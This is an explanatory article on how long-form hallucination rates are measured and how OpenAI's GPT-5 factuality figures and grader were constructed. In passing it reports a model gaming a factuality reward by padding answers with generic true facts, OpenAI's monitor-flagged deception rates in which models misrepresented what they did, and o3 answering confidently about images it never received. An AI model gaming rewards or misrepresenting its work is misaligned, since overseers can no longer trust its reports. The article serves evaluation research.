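# Reported reductions in long-form hallucination in the 2025 releases of frontier AI developers

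## What is a long-form hallucination rate?

A long-form hallucination rate measures how often hallucinations occur in a language model's answers of a paragraph or more, where one answer may contain dozens of separate facts. In AI, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case, a wrong birth date, or a credit for an actor in a film they were never in. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compose text piece by piece from patterns in their training material, and this process doesn't guarantee that a fluent sentence is true.

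In 2025 several developers cited such rates when they launched new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the GPT-5 models in August, reported that the new models had much lower rates on long answers than older OpenAI models did. The meaning of these percentages depends on how evaluators split the answers into parts, what they checked the parts against, and what they counted as an error.

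### Splitting, checking, counting

Most methods share three steps, which *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) calls decomposition, retrieval and verification. The first step splits the answer into claims, each a single checkable factual statement. The second looks for evidence on each claim, in Wikipedia or through a web search. The third compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. People can do all of this by hand, but usually another language model, called a grader, splits the answer and judges the claims.

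Suppose a chatbot writes this biography of an invented person: "Ingrid Solvang was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1891. She studied in Oslo, took her doctorate in 1919 and taught at the University of Copenhagen for twenty years. She described two new species of Arctic moss and died in 1962." A grader might produce the following list.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Solvang was Norwegian | Supported |
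| Solvang was a botanist | Supported |
| She was born in Bergen | Supported |
| She was born in 1891 | Supported |
| She studied in Oslo | Supported |
| She took her doctorate in 1919 | Contradicted: the source has 1921 |
| She taught at the University of Copenhagen | Supported |
| She taught there for twenty years | No evidence either way |
| She described two new species of Arctic moss | Supported |
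| She died in 1962 | Supported |

The claim-level error rate, which developers usually call the hallucination rate, is the share of claims that the grader judges false. In this example it is 10% if only the contradicted claim counts, and 20% if the claim without evidence counts too. This choice can change the rate a lot. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from model answers against search results, the evidence supported 55% of them, contradicted under 3%, and was inconclusive for the rest. Their method counts both inconclusive and contradicted claims as "unsupported".

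The rate also depends on how the grader splits an answer into claims. A grader that also listed "Solvang was a person" and "Solvang was a scientist" would lower the stricter rate from two in ten to two in twelve without any change in the biography. Splitting can also leave a claim incomplete. In an example from *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an answer said that the price of gold would fall if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim left out the condition. The study's annotators found that about 13% of the 451 claims they examined were incomplete in similar ways.

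### FActScore and the Wikipedia check

The three-step method draws heavily on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which used biographies because they consist mostly of specific statements that people can look up. The researchers selected 183 people of widely varying fame from Wikidata, a public database, all with Wikipedia pages, and gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. Human annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against English Wikipedia.

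An answer's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores, excluding cases where it did not respond. The version of ChatGPT available then scored 58%, and Perplexity's search-based system scored 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure.

"Claim-level error rate" can mean either the average of each answer's error rate or the error rate across all claims pooled, and the two can differ. If one biography has 2 errors in 10 claims and another has 2 in 40, the average is 12.5%, while the pooled rate is 4 in 50, or 8%.

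Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true. Its best variants came within two points of the human score for a model as a whole. The researchers ran it on 500 people outside the original 183, so later work gives either number as the size of FActScore.

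The main weakness of this method is that the reference source may omit true facts. For example, a true statement about who directed one of the actor Lanny Flaherty's films is marked unsupported when checked against his Wikipedia page, because that fact is on the film's page instead. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss this case in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked annotators with access to the whole internet to judge 786 biographical facts, and the automatic FActScore agreed with the annotators on 70% of them.

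### LongFact, SAFE and VeriScore

LongFact, from 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. GPT-4 wrote its 2,280 prompts, which cover 38 topics, from chemistry to historical events. The set has two parts. Prompts in LongFact-Objects are about specific things such as a person or a place, and those in LongFact-Concepts are about broader ideas. Because LongFact has no reference answers, it is paired with a scoring procedure, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE).

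SAFE reuses FActScore's way of extracting facts and adds several steps:

1. A language model rewrites each fact so that it stands alone, replacing "the film" with the film's name.
2. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the question.
3. It sends Google up to five search queries for each remaining fact.
4. It labels the fact as supported or not supported by the results.

On the same 786 facts, Zhao and colleagues measured 84% agreement between SAFE and people. They also found SAFE slow, at about 28 minutes and $0.49 per answer. That agreement is high by the standards of the field but still coarse compared with the error rates developers now report. If a grader wrongly rejects 3 in 100 true claims, a model with a real error rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of about 5%, and a model with a real rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of about 4%. Halving the real errors would therefore lower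 the published rate by only about a fifth.

VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, reworks both predecessors. Its extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbours and lists only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinion and metaphor. Each claim is then used as a Google query, and a language model judges it against up to ten results. In a blind comparison, annotators preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. On VeriScore's scale, which combines accuracy with coverage, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 86.7 on LongFact but 56.7 on biographies. Part of the gap may come from the questions, because a generic answer contains little that can be wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which builds a larger successor to LongFact, notes that the original prompts often draw vague and generic answers.

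### Old names, new scoring

Many later users of LongFact keep the prompts and replace the rest of the method. *IUQ* (2026), a paper on measuring models' uncertainty, takes 50 LongFact prompts that have their own Wikipedia entries and checks the answers against Wikipedia instead of Google Search, with GPT-4o as judge. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 LongFact-Objects prompts and scores the answers with VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore, but with GPT-5 as its model. For GPT-5, OpenAI took prompts from both sets and graded the answers with its own model o3, which had web access.

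None of this is improper, and a stronger grader may well be better. But a reader who sees "LongFact" or "FActScore" beside a percentage learns which questions the model received and very little about how the answers were graded. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grading choices while trying to reproduce five published methods for making models more accurate. The evidence source, the judging model and the setting for expected length each changed the scores more than any of the five methods did. Two developers' "LongFact" figures therefore can't be used to compare their models unless the grading was the same. Comparisons within one developer's table are more reliable when the same grader is used for all models.

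### Claims and whole answers

The response-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one error, or in some reports at least one major error. It may be more useful than the share of wrong claims to a reader who wants to know whether a text contains any mistakes. For the single Solvang biography above, the rate is 100% because one date is wrong, but it would be 0% under a rule that ignored small date errors.

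If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a claim-level rate of 4.5%, this probability is about 29% for an answer with 7.5 claims and 75% for one with 30. Halving the claim-level rate to 2.25% lowers these probabilities to about 16% and 49%. When answers are long, the same improvement in a model can therefore cut the claim-level rate by half but the response-level rate by only a third.

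Errors within an answer are not fully independent. Zhao and colleagues found that in GPT-4o's biographies, one unsupported fact makes the next slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, and that the effect then disappears. They tested only the order of errors within an answer, but errors also cluster by subject, as FActScore's results on obscure people show. If all the errors behind a 4.5% average fell in one answer out of ten, only about 10% of answers would contain a mistake, but those answers would contain many. Measuring a response-level rate therefore requires counting the answers that contain errors, because it can't be reliably derived from the claim-level rate.

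### Precision and recall

Everything so far concerns precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. Recall is the share of the facts an answer should include that it does include. If a good encyclopaedia entry on Solvang would contain 16 facts and the chatbot's biography gets 8 of them right, its recall is 50%. Its precision is 80%, counting the claim without evidence as an error.

A hallucination rate is one minus precision, so it does not measure how much correct information a response leaves out. If the biography is cut to "Ingrid Solvang (1891–1962) was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen", five claims remain, all true. The hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero, but recall drops to 31%. Vaguer wording, such as "She took her doctorate after the First World War and later taught in Copenhagen", also removes both errors.

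Response length alone can change the hallucination rate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the same biographies at different lengths, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. Asking for the shorter version therefore cut the error rate by about 42%, from 9.5% to 5.5%, with no change to the model. In descriptions of things other than people, errors rose from 1.9% to 3.1% over the same range. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the model running out of facts it can reproduce reliably.

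Measuring recall requires deciding what a complete answer contains. SAFE and VeriScore avoid this problem by setting a fixed number *K* of expected facts. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, capped at 100%, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. With *K* set at 10, the ten-claim biography scores 80% and the five-claim stub 67%, so the stub no longer scores higher. Liu and colleagues object that a single *K* is too high for simple questions and too low for complicated ones, so they build a list of reference facts for each question. F1@K also counts true but irrelevant claims as supported, so padding can raise the score. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

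These loopholes become more serious once a developer trains a model on the score. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, found that rewarding precision alone produced much shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well did not remove the loopholes. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of their early models identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

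Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which generate long intermediate working before the final answer. These models do well in mathematics and programming, but the same Meta team found that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had long-form hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than those of comparable models without the reasoning step. A developer that compares a new reasoning model with an older one may therefore be using a high baseline.

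### Abstention and short questions

Abstention means declining to give a specific answer when unsure. FActScore leaves abstentions out of the average. In the original study, ChatGPT declined to write about 14% of the biographies, while InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, declined 0.5%. Their scores therefore cover different sets of people, and the people a model skips are presumably harder to write about. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts per answer beside the score, so that readers can see whether a model became more accurate or just said less.

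Abstention is easier to see in SimpleQA, a test that often appears in the same launch documents. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions with a single correct answer each, and a grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In their results, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and almost never abstained, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and left 35% unattempted, so it gave far fewer wrong answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels and redundant questions in the original and published a 1,000-question version in *SimpleQA Verified*.

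A model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA is not a reliable estimate of its long-form rate. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so error rates are far higher than for ordinary long answers, and Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long text. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, once alone and once inside a longer request, and found that the short and long answers systematically disagreed. For example, a model could give Einstein's year of birth correctly when asked for it but get it wrong when writing about his life.

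## What did OpenAI report for GPT-5, with browsing on and off?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and published error figures for LongFact and FActScore prompts, for requests like those ChatGPT users send, and for SimpleQA's short questions. It emphasized the comparison between its new reasoning model and o3, the reasoning model that GPT-5 replaced. The new model's claim-level error rate was 81% to 85% lower than o3's on the LongFact and FActScore prompts and 65% lower on the ChatGPT-style requests. On SimpleQA, the new model gave only 13% fewer wrong answers.

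"GPT-5" refers to several models. In ChatGPT, a router sends each request either to gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, or to gpt-5-thinking, which reasons first. There are also two smaller reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano. OpenAI's system card lists a predecessor for each: GPT-4o for gpt-5-main, o3 for gpt-5-thinking, o4-mini for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and GPT-4.1-nano for gpt-5-thinking-nano. The headline reductions in hallucination for long answers are for gpt-5-thinking, so they don't describe every answer a ChatGPT user receives.

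OpenAI ran the LongFact and FActScore tests with and without web search. ChatGPT can search the web by default, but many requests come through the API, which other companies' software uses, and these often don't include search. OpenAI says it therefore trained the models both to browse well and to make fewer false statements from memory.

### LongFact and FActScore prompts

The figures below are claim-level error rates, with o3 as the grader. With browsing on, OpenAI charted only the reasoning models.

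| Browsing on | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

With browsing off, OpenAI added the two models that answer without reasoning first, gpt-5-main and GPT-4o.

| Browsing off | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
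|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

The biggest gap in percentage points between o3 and gpt-5-thinking is on biographies without search. At the reported rates, o3 would make about 12 errors in a biography with 50 claims, and gpt-5-thinking would make about 2. With search, o3 would make about 3, and gpt-5-thinking would make one error in every two biographies. Search probably helped most on biographies because many of FActScore's names are obscure.

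Without search, gpt-5-thinking had lower hallucination rates than o3 had with search on all three sets of prompts. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on gpt-5-thinking being better at searching, although it may also be better at that.

Search didn't help every model on every set. On LongFact-Concepts, o4-mini's rate rose from 2.3% without search to 3.1% with it. OpenAI doesn't comment on the increase. Web pages may have given the model more specific things to say about broad topics, and specific statements are easier to get wrong. The rates alone can't show whether that happened.

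The results for gpt-5-main are much less favourable. Without search, it had a slightly lower rate than GPT-4o on LongFact-Concepts and higher rates on LongFact-Objects and FActScore. GPT-4o's rates were also slightly lower than gpt-5-thinking's on the two LongFact sets, so gpt-5-thinking would have shown no reduction there with GPT-4o as the baseline. OpenAI's written summary of these tests compares the GPT-5 reasoning models only with o3 and o4-mini.

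### Do the headline phrases match the tables?

OpenAI described the improvement over o3 in three ways on the same day. The system card reports that gpt-5-thinking makes "over 5 times fewer factual errors" with browsing on and off. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the main launch post, gives "about six times fewer", and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives "~80% fewer factual errors". Five times fewer is an 80% reduction, and six times fewer is a reduction of about 83%.

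With browsing on, o3's rates are 6.4, 6.4 and 5.7 times gpt-5-thinking's, in the order of the table's columns. With browsing off, they are 5.4, 5.6 and 6.5 times as high. "Over 5 times" is therefore true in all six cases, even allowing for the rates being rounded to one decimal place, which means the smallest ratio, on LongFact-Concepts with browsing off, could be as low as 5.1. "About six times" fits the middle of the range. Averaging each model's three rates before dividing gives 6.1 in both settings, which may be how OpenAI arrived at the phrase.

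The ratios vary more for the smaller models. With browsing on, o4-mini's rates were about five times gpt-5-thinking-mini's on every set. With browsing off, the ratio was 2.6 on LongFact-Concepts, 5.3 on LongFact-Objects and 10.2 on FActScore. OpenAI published no score for GPT-4.1-nano, so gpt-5-thinking-nano has no direct baseline in these tests.

### A second set of figures on the same day

The developer page also lists LongFact and FActScore results without search, and they differ slightly from the system card's. In the API, GPT-5 is the reasoning model, so its row corresponds to gpt-5-thinking. Each cell below gives the system card's rate on the left and the developer page's on the right.

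| Browsing off | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | 1.1% / 1.0% | 1.4% / 1.2% | 3.7% / 2.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.9% / 0.7% | 1.8% / 1.3% | 3.7% / 3.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.9% / 1.0% | 3.1% / 2.8% | 7.8% / 7.3% |
| o3 | 5.9% / 5.2% | 7.9% / 6.8% | 24.2% / 23.5% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% / 3.0% | 9.6% / 8.9% | 37.7% / 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | none / 0.7% | none / 1.1% | none / 6.7% |
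| GPT-4.1 mini | none / 1.1% | none / 1.8% | none / 10.9% |

The developer page has the lower rate in 12 of the 15 cells where both documents report one. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The grading method was presumably the same, since OpenAI refers developers to the system card for the details. The developer page says the reasoning models ran at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers, but the system card's section on these tests gives no effort level. A different setting could have produced gaps of this size, and so could rerunning the tests, since both the models and the grader vary from run to run.

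OpenAI notes in the system card that its figures for live models such as o3 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the values it published when those models launched. This accounts for disagreements with older documents, but it doesn't explain why two documents published on the same day disagree about both o3 and GPT-5.

The discrepancy hardly affects the "~80% fewer" claim. By the developer page's figures, GPT-5's rates are 81%, 82% and 88% below o3's, so the claim understates the result on biographies. But when rates are small, a slight difference can change the ratio between them considerably. GPT-5's rate on FActScore is less than one percentage point lower in the developer table than in the system card, and this raises the ratio of o3's rate to GPT-5's from 6.5 to 8.4. Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a model without reasoning that OpenAI released in April 2025, had lower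 rates than GPT-5 on both LongFact sets.

### Requests from ChatGPT users

OpenAI also tested its models on production prompts, which are anonymised requests chosen to resemble what people ask ChatGPT. It ran this test only with browsing on. Another model with web access checked each answer for factual errors and classed them as minor or major. OpenAI charted three numbers for each model.

| Production prompts, browsing on | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
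|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

At the claim level, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 65% lower than o3's, and gpt-5-main's was 26% lower than GPT-4o's. At the response level, the reductions were 78% for gpt-5-thinking and 44% for gpt-5-main. The system card gives these percentages, and calculating them from the chart's numbers produces the same results.

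The claim-level rate for gpt-5-thinking is 4.5% here, compared with 1.0% or less on LongFact and FActScore with browsing on. This may be partly because users' requests are harder or more varied. The tests also grade answers differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

The share of incorrect claims includes minor errors, while the share of answers counts only major ones. An answer with three minor errors and no major ones adds three errors to the first column and none to the second. The near match between 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking is a coincidence.

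Mixing the columns produces wrong comparisons. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*, a newsletter article, reported that GPT-5's hallucination rate was 26% smaller than GPT-4o's and gave "11.6% vs 20.6%" as the underlying numbers. The 26% is a reduction in wrong claims, but 11.6% and 20.6% are shares of answers, and the reduction between them is 44%. The article made the same mistake for o3, pairing the 65% reduction with 4.8% and 22%. Comparing gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% with o3's 22.0% would give an 80% reduction, which is meaningless because the first figure is a share of claims and the second is a share of answers.

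OpenAI's launch post was also imprecise about what was measured. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's responses are about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain "a factual error", and about 80% less likely than o3's when GPT-5 is thinking. These are the 44% and 78% reductions rounded up, and they count only answers with a major error. A reader could conclude that 95% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contain no mistakes, which OpenAI didn't measure.

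If the chart's 4.5% is a rate across all claims pooled, then its 7.2 correct claims per answer imply an average of about 7.5 claims per answer, including 0.34 wrong ones. The share of answers with any error, major or minor, must then be between 4.8% and 34%.

By the same arithmetic, if errors occurred independently across claims, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 70% of o3's would contain at least one, a reduction of 58%. The share of answers with a major error fell by more, 78%. This suggests that either a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's errors than of o3's were major, or its errors were more concentrated in a few answers. The split between minor and major errors would show which, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

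The last column helps rule out the possibility that the new models made fewer errors only because they said less. On average, answers from gpt-5-thinking had 0.5 fewer correct claims than o3's, but also about 0.8 fewer wrong ones. The tradeoff was worse for gpt-5-main, whose answers had 0.9 fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's and only about 0.4 fewer wrong ones. Its 26% reduction came with about 13% fewer correct claims.

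### Health questions and deception

Another launch result that often appears beside these rates comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations scored against criteria that physicians defined. OpenAI reported that hallucinations in a set of difficult conversations were eight times less frequent for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. At least two physicians had validated each example in that set. The score is an average over such criteria and doesn't count the claims in an answer, so it isn't a claim-level rate.

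OpenAI also published rates of deception, meaning answers that misrepresent what the model did or how it reasoned. A monitoring program that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's in a sample that resembled real use. The 4.8% for o3 is unrelated to the 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers that contained a major factual error. In a related test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. It reported that o3 still answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This is a large improvement, but the test measures whether a model admits that it lacks something it needs, which is little guide to the accuracy of long answers.

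### SimpleQA and abstention

OpenAI tested the models on SimpleQA without web access. For each model, it reported the share of questions answered correctly and a "hallucination rate", which here means the share of all questions answered wrongly. The model abstained on the remaining questions.

| SimpleQA, no web | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
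| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |

For every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking gave one more correct answer than o3, gave six fewer wrong ones, and declined to answer five more. OpenAI called this a "slight improvement".

The smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, changed far more. It gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini, and two fewer correct ones. In its September 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI used this comparison to argue that tests which count only correct answers encourage guessing. On such a test o4-mini would rank higher, by 24% to 22%, although it answered three quarters of the questions wrongly.

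gpt-5-thinking-mini also abstained selectively. If o4-mini had skipped half of the questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% correctly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini. gpt-5-thinking-nano wasn't selective in this way. It abstained on even more questions but was wrong on 74% of those it attempted.

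OpenAI reported in *Introducing SimpleQA* that two earlier reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and suggested that reasoning may help a model recognise when it lacks the answer. The later reasoning models o3 and o4-mini look like exceptions, since they attempted nearly every question.

Without search, gpt-5-thinking answered about as many SimpleQA questions correctly as o3 did, which suggests that its factual knowledge was little better. But its error rate on biographies was 3.7%, against 24.2% for o3. The most plausible explanation is that the newer model is better at leaving out uncertain claims. This is possible in a long answer such as a biography, where the facts to include aren't fixed, but a SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact.

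The results for gpt-5-thinking-mini support the same conclusion. It answered only 22% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, against 55% for gpt-5-thinking, yet both had an error rate of 3.7% on biographies without search. A model that knows much less can reach the same rate if it writes less, keeps to better-known facts or declines to write some biographies. OpenAI published the number of correct claims per answer for production prompts but not for LongFact and FActScore, and it gave no abstention rate for the biographies. How much each of these behaviors contributed to the reduction is therefore unknown.

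## How did OpenAI's grader decide that a claim was false?

On the LongFact and FActScore prompts, the grader was o3, which was also the main baseline. It listed the factual claims in each answer, then searched the web for evidence and marked each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI published the instructions for both steps in Appendix 2 of the GPT-5 system card. It explained much less about how it turned the verdicts into percentages, and it didn't publish the instructions for the separate grader that scored answers to production prompts.

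### Listing the claims

For each answer, o3 received the prompt and the tested model's full response, and returned a list of claims. OpenAI told o3 to write each claim as a single sentence that made sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns, and to skip anything imaginative, such as events in a short story. o3 also had to list a repeated claim only once, so a wrong date that appears three times in an answer counts as one error.

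The biography of Ingrid Solvang, the invented botanist from the earlier example, contains this sentence: "She studied in Oslo, took her doctorate in 1919 and taught at the University of Copenhagen for twenty years." From it, o3 might list four claims:

1. Ingrid Solvang studied in Oslo.
2. Ingrid Solvang took her doctorate in 1919.
3. Ingrid Solvang taught at the University of Copenhagen.
4. Ingrid Solvang taught at the University of Copenhagen for twenty years.

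The instructions include a worked example that splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, including that he is an American politician. An error rate of 1% therefore means that one in a hundred such small claims is false, and almost any model would get many of them right.

o3 also had to leave out irrelevant claims, but OpenAI set a loose standard. A claim is relevant if its subject appears in the prompt or is related to a subject that does. A remark about the history of the University of Copenhagen would probably stay on the Solvang list and, if true, lower the error rate. A stricter filter might cause different problems. When Amatya and colleagues compared a language model's relevance decisions with those of human annotators, the model was right about 99% of the claims it kept and only 55% of those it removed.

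The list of claims can also vary from run to run. Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, and the two lists matched exactly for fewer than half of the answers. OpenAI doesn't report how stable o3's lists were.

### Checking the claims

OpenAI grouped the claims into batches of up to ten and gave each batch, with the prompt and the full response, to an instance of o3 that could browse the web. The Solvang biography has ten claims, so it fills one batch.

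o3 could run up to three searches for each claim and use one source for several claims. Suppose it finds a university history which confirms that Solvang studied in Oslo and taught in Copenhagen, dates her doctorate to 1921, and doesn't mention how long she taught. o3 would mark claims 1 and 3 true and claim 2 false. Claim 4 would be unsure, the verdict that OpenAI prescribed for ambiguous claims and inconclusive evidence. With each verdict o3 also returned its reasoning, links and excerpts, which a person could check later.

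Another rule keeps mistakes in the listing step from counting against the tested model. If the evidence contradicts the claim as o3 rewrote it but not the response itself, the claim isn't a factual error. To mark a claim false, o3 had to explain how the evidence contradicts both. Suppose the listing step had turned claim 4 into "Ingrid Solvang taught at the University of Copenhagen for twenty years from 1919", and a staff register shows that she started in 1925. The biography never gives a starting year, so o3 shouldn't mark the claim false. The doctorate is different because the biography itself gives 1919.

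The rule is sensible because listing errors are common in this kind of pipeline, but it also lets o3 excuse a real error by reading a vague sentence generously. Together with the "unsure" option, it makes the grader more likely to miss an error than to mark a correct claim as false.

### Extra instructions for browsing off

When the tested model had no web access, OpenAI added instructions to each step. In the listing step, o3 had to ignore statements about what information is available online, such as a remark that no reliable sources exist on a topic. In the checking step, it could not mark such statements as false, even if they were.

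The checking instructions also warn about statements that the listing step distorted. If the Solvang biography ended with "I'm not finding any students she supervised", the listing step might produce "Ingrid Solvang supervised no students". A search could refute that claim, but the original sentence only reported that the model had found none, so o3 shouldn't count it as an error.

These additions keep the test from penalizing a model for admitting ignorance. But an answer made up entirely of such admissions leaves o3 with nothing to grade, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it scored answers without claims. In extreme cases, this choice can greatly change a model's score. Amatya and colleagues gave answers without claims a precision of zero. One of their models often replied to long-form requests with a single word, and leaving out its answers without claims raised its precision on one test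 from 10% to 78%.

### The human check of the other grader

The grader that OpenAI compared with people was the one for production prompts. People independently judged claims that this grader had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did.

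Agreement of 75% is slightly below what two people reach with each other in similar work. The two annotators in Amatya and colleagues' audit agreed on 78% of 300 claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a study of AI search answers, two annotators agreed on 88% of 49 claims.

The 75% agreement between the grader and people is hard to interpret without knowing which claims people checked. On production prompts, the grader flagged between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims, depending on the model. In a sample with that mix, at most 12.9% of claims could be ones that the grader rejected and people accepted. Nearly half of the disagreements would then have to be claims that people rejected and the grader accepted, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion. More likely, the sample contained a far higher share of flagged claims than normal. That is a reasonable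 way to test a grader, but it means nobody can convert the 75% into a rate of missed errors or false alarms.

Good evidence supports the idea that a grader can outperform people. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hired PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest, with four unsupported claims for every supported one. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although marking them all unsupported would have scored 80%. After four rounds of reviewing AI agents' verdicts and evidence, their accuracy reached 90.9%. OpenAI's inspection of disagreements resembles those later rounds, so its reviewers may well have been more reliable than the people who made the first judgments. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that,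 on pairs of long factual answers, AI annotators with external tools matched the researchers' own labels more often than human annotators did.

A grader can also find more errors than people because it applies a stricter standard. In a sample of 102 claims from the AI search audit, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that an annotator had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the model applying their criterion for overstated claims more strictly to borderline cases. OpenAI's reviewers judged the extra errors its grader found to be real, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of disagreements or whether the reviewers knew which verdict came from the grader.

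The validation of the production grader is only indirect evidence about the o3 grader used on LongFact and FActScore. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two graders share a model or instructions. Only the production grader sorts errors into major and minor, and evidence is probably scarcer for FActScore's obscure subjects than for most production prompts. The result makes it plausible that a model with web access can check claims about as well as a person working alone, but it doesn't give the o3 grader's error rates.

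### What OpenAI left out

The most important detail OpenAI omits is how it counts "unsure" claims in the error rate. If o3 marked 95 claims true, 1 false and 4 unsure, the error rate would be 1% counting unsure claims as correct, about 1.04% excluding them, and 5% counting them as errors.

Researchers have used all of these conventions. VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes a web-search checker that marks vague or unverifiable claims as true, to avoid false alarms. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, excluded claims that lacked enough evidence when training a truthfulness scorer.

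Counting undecided claims as errors can change a model's error rate by more than the real differences between models. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had professional annotators check claims from 170 model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Of the 1,738 claims that the annotators could evaluate, the evidence refuted 14% and left 32% undecided. The error rate is therefore 14% if only refuted claims count as errors and 47% if undecided claims count too. The annotators could use only approved sources, which probably raised the undecided share.

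OpenAI probably counted only false claims as errors, not unsure ones. gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on LongFact-Concepts was 0.6%, which would be surprisingly low for false and unsure claims combined in long answers on broad topics. However, OpenAI introduces its rates as "Following FActScore and LongFact", and the scoring methods of both treat unsupported claims as errors, which suggests that unsure claims count too. If only false claims counted, errors too obscure for three searches to settle would not raise a model's rate.

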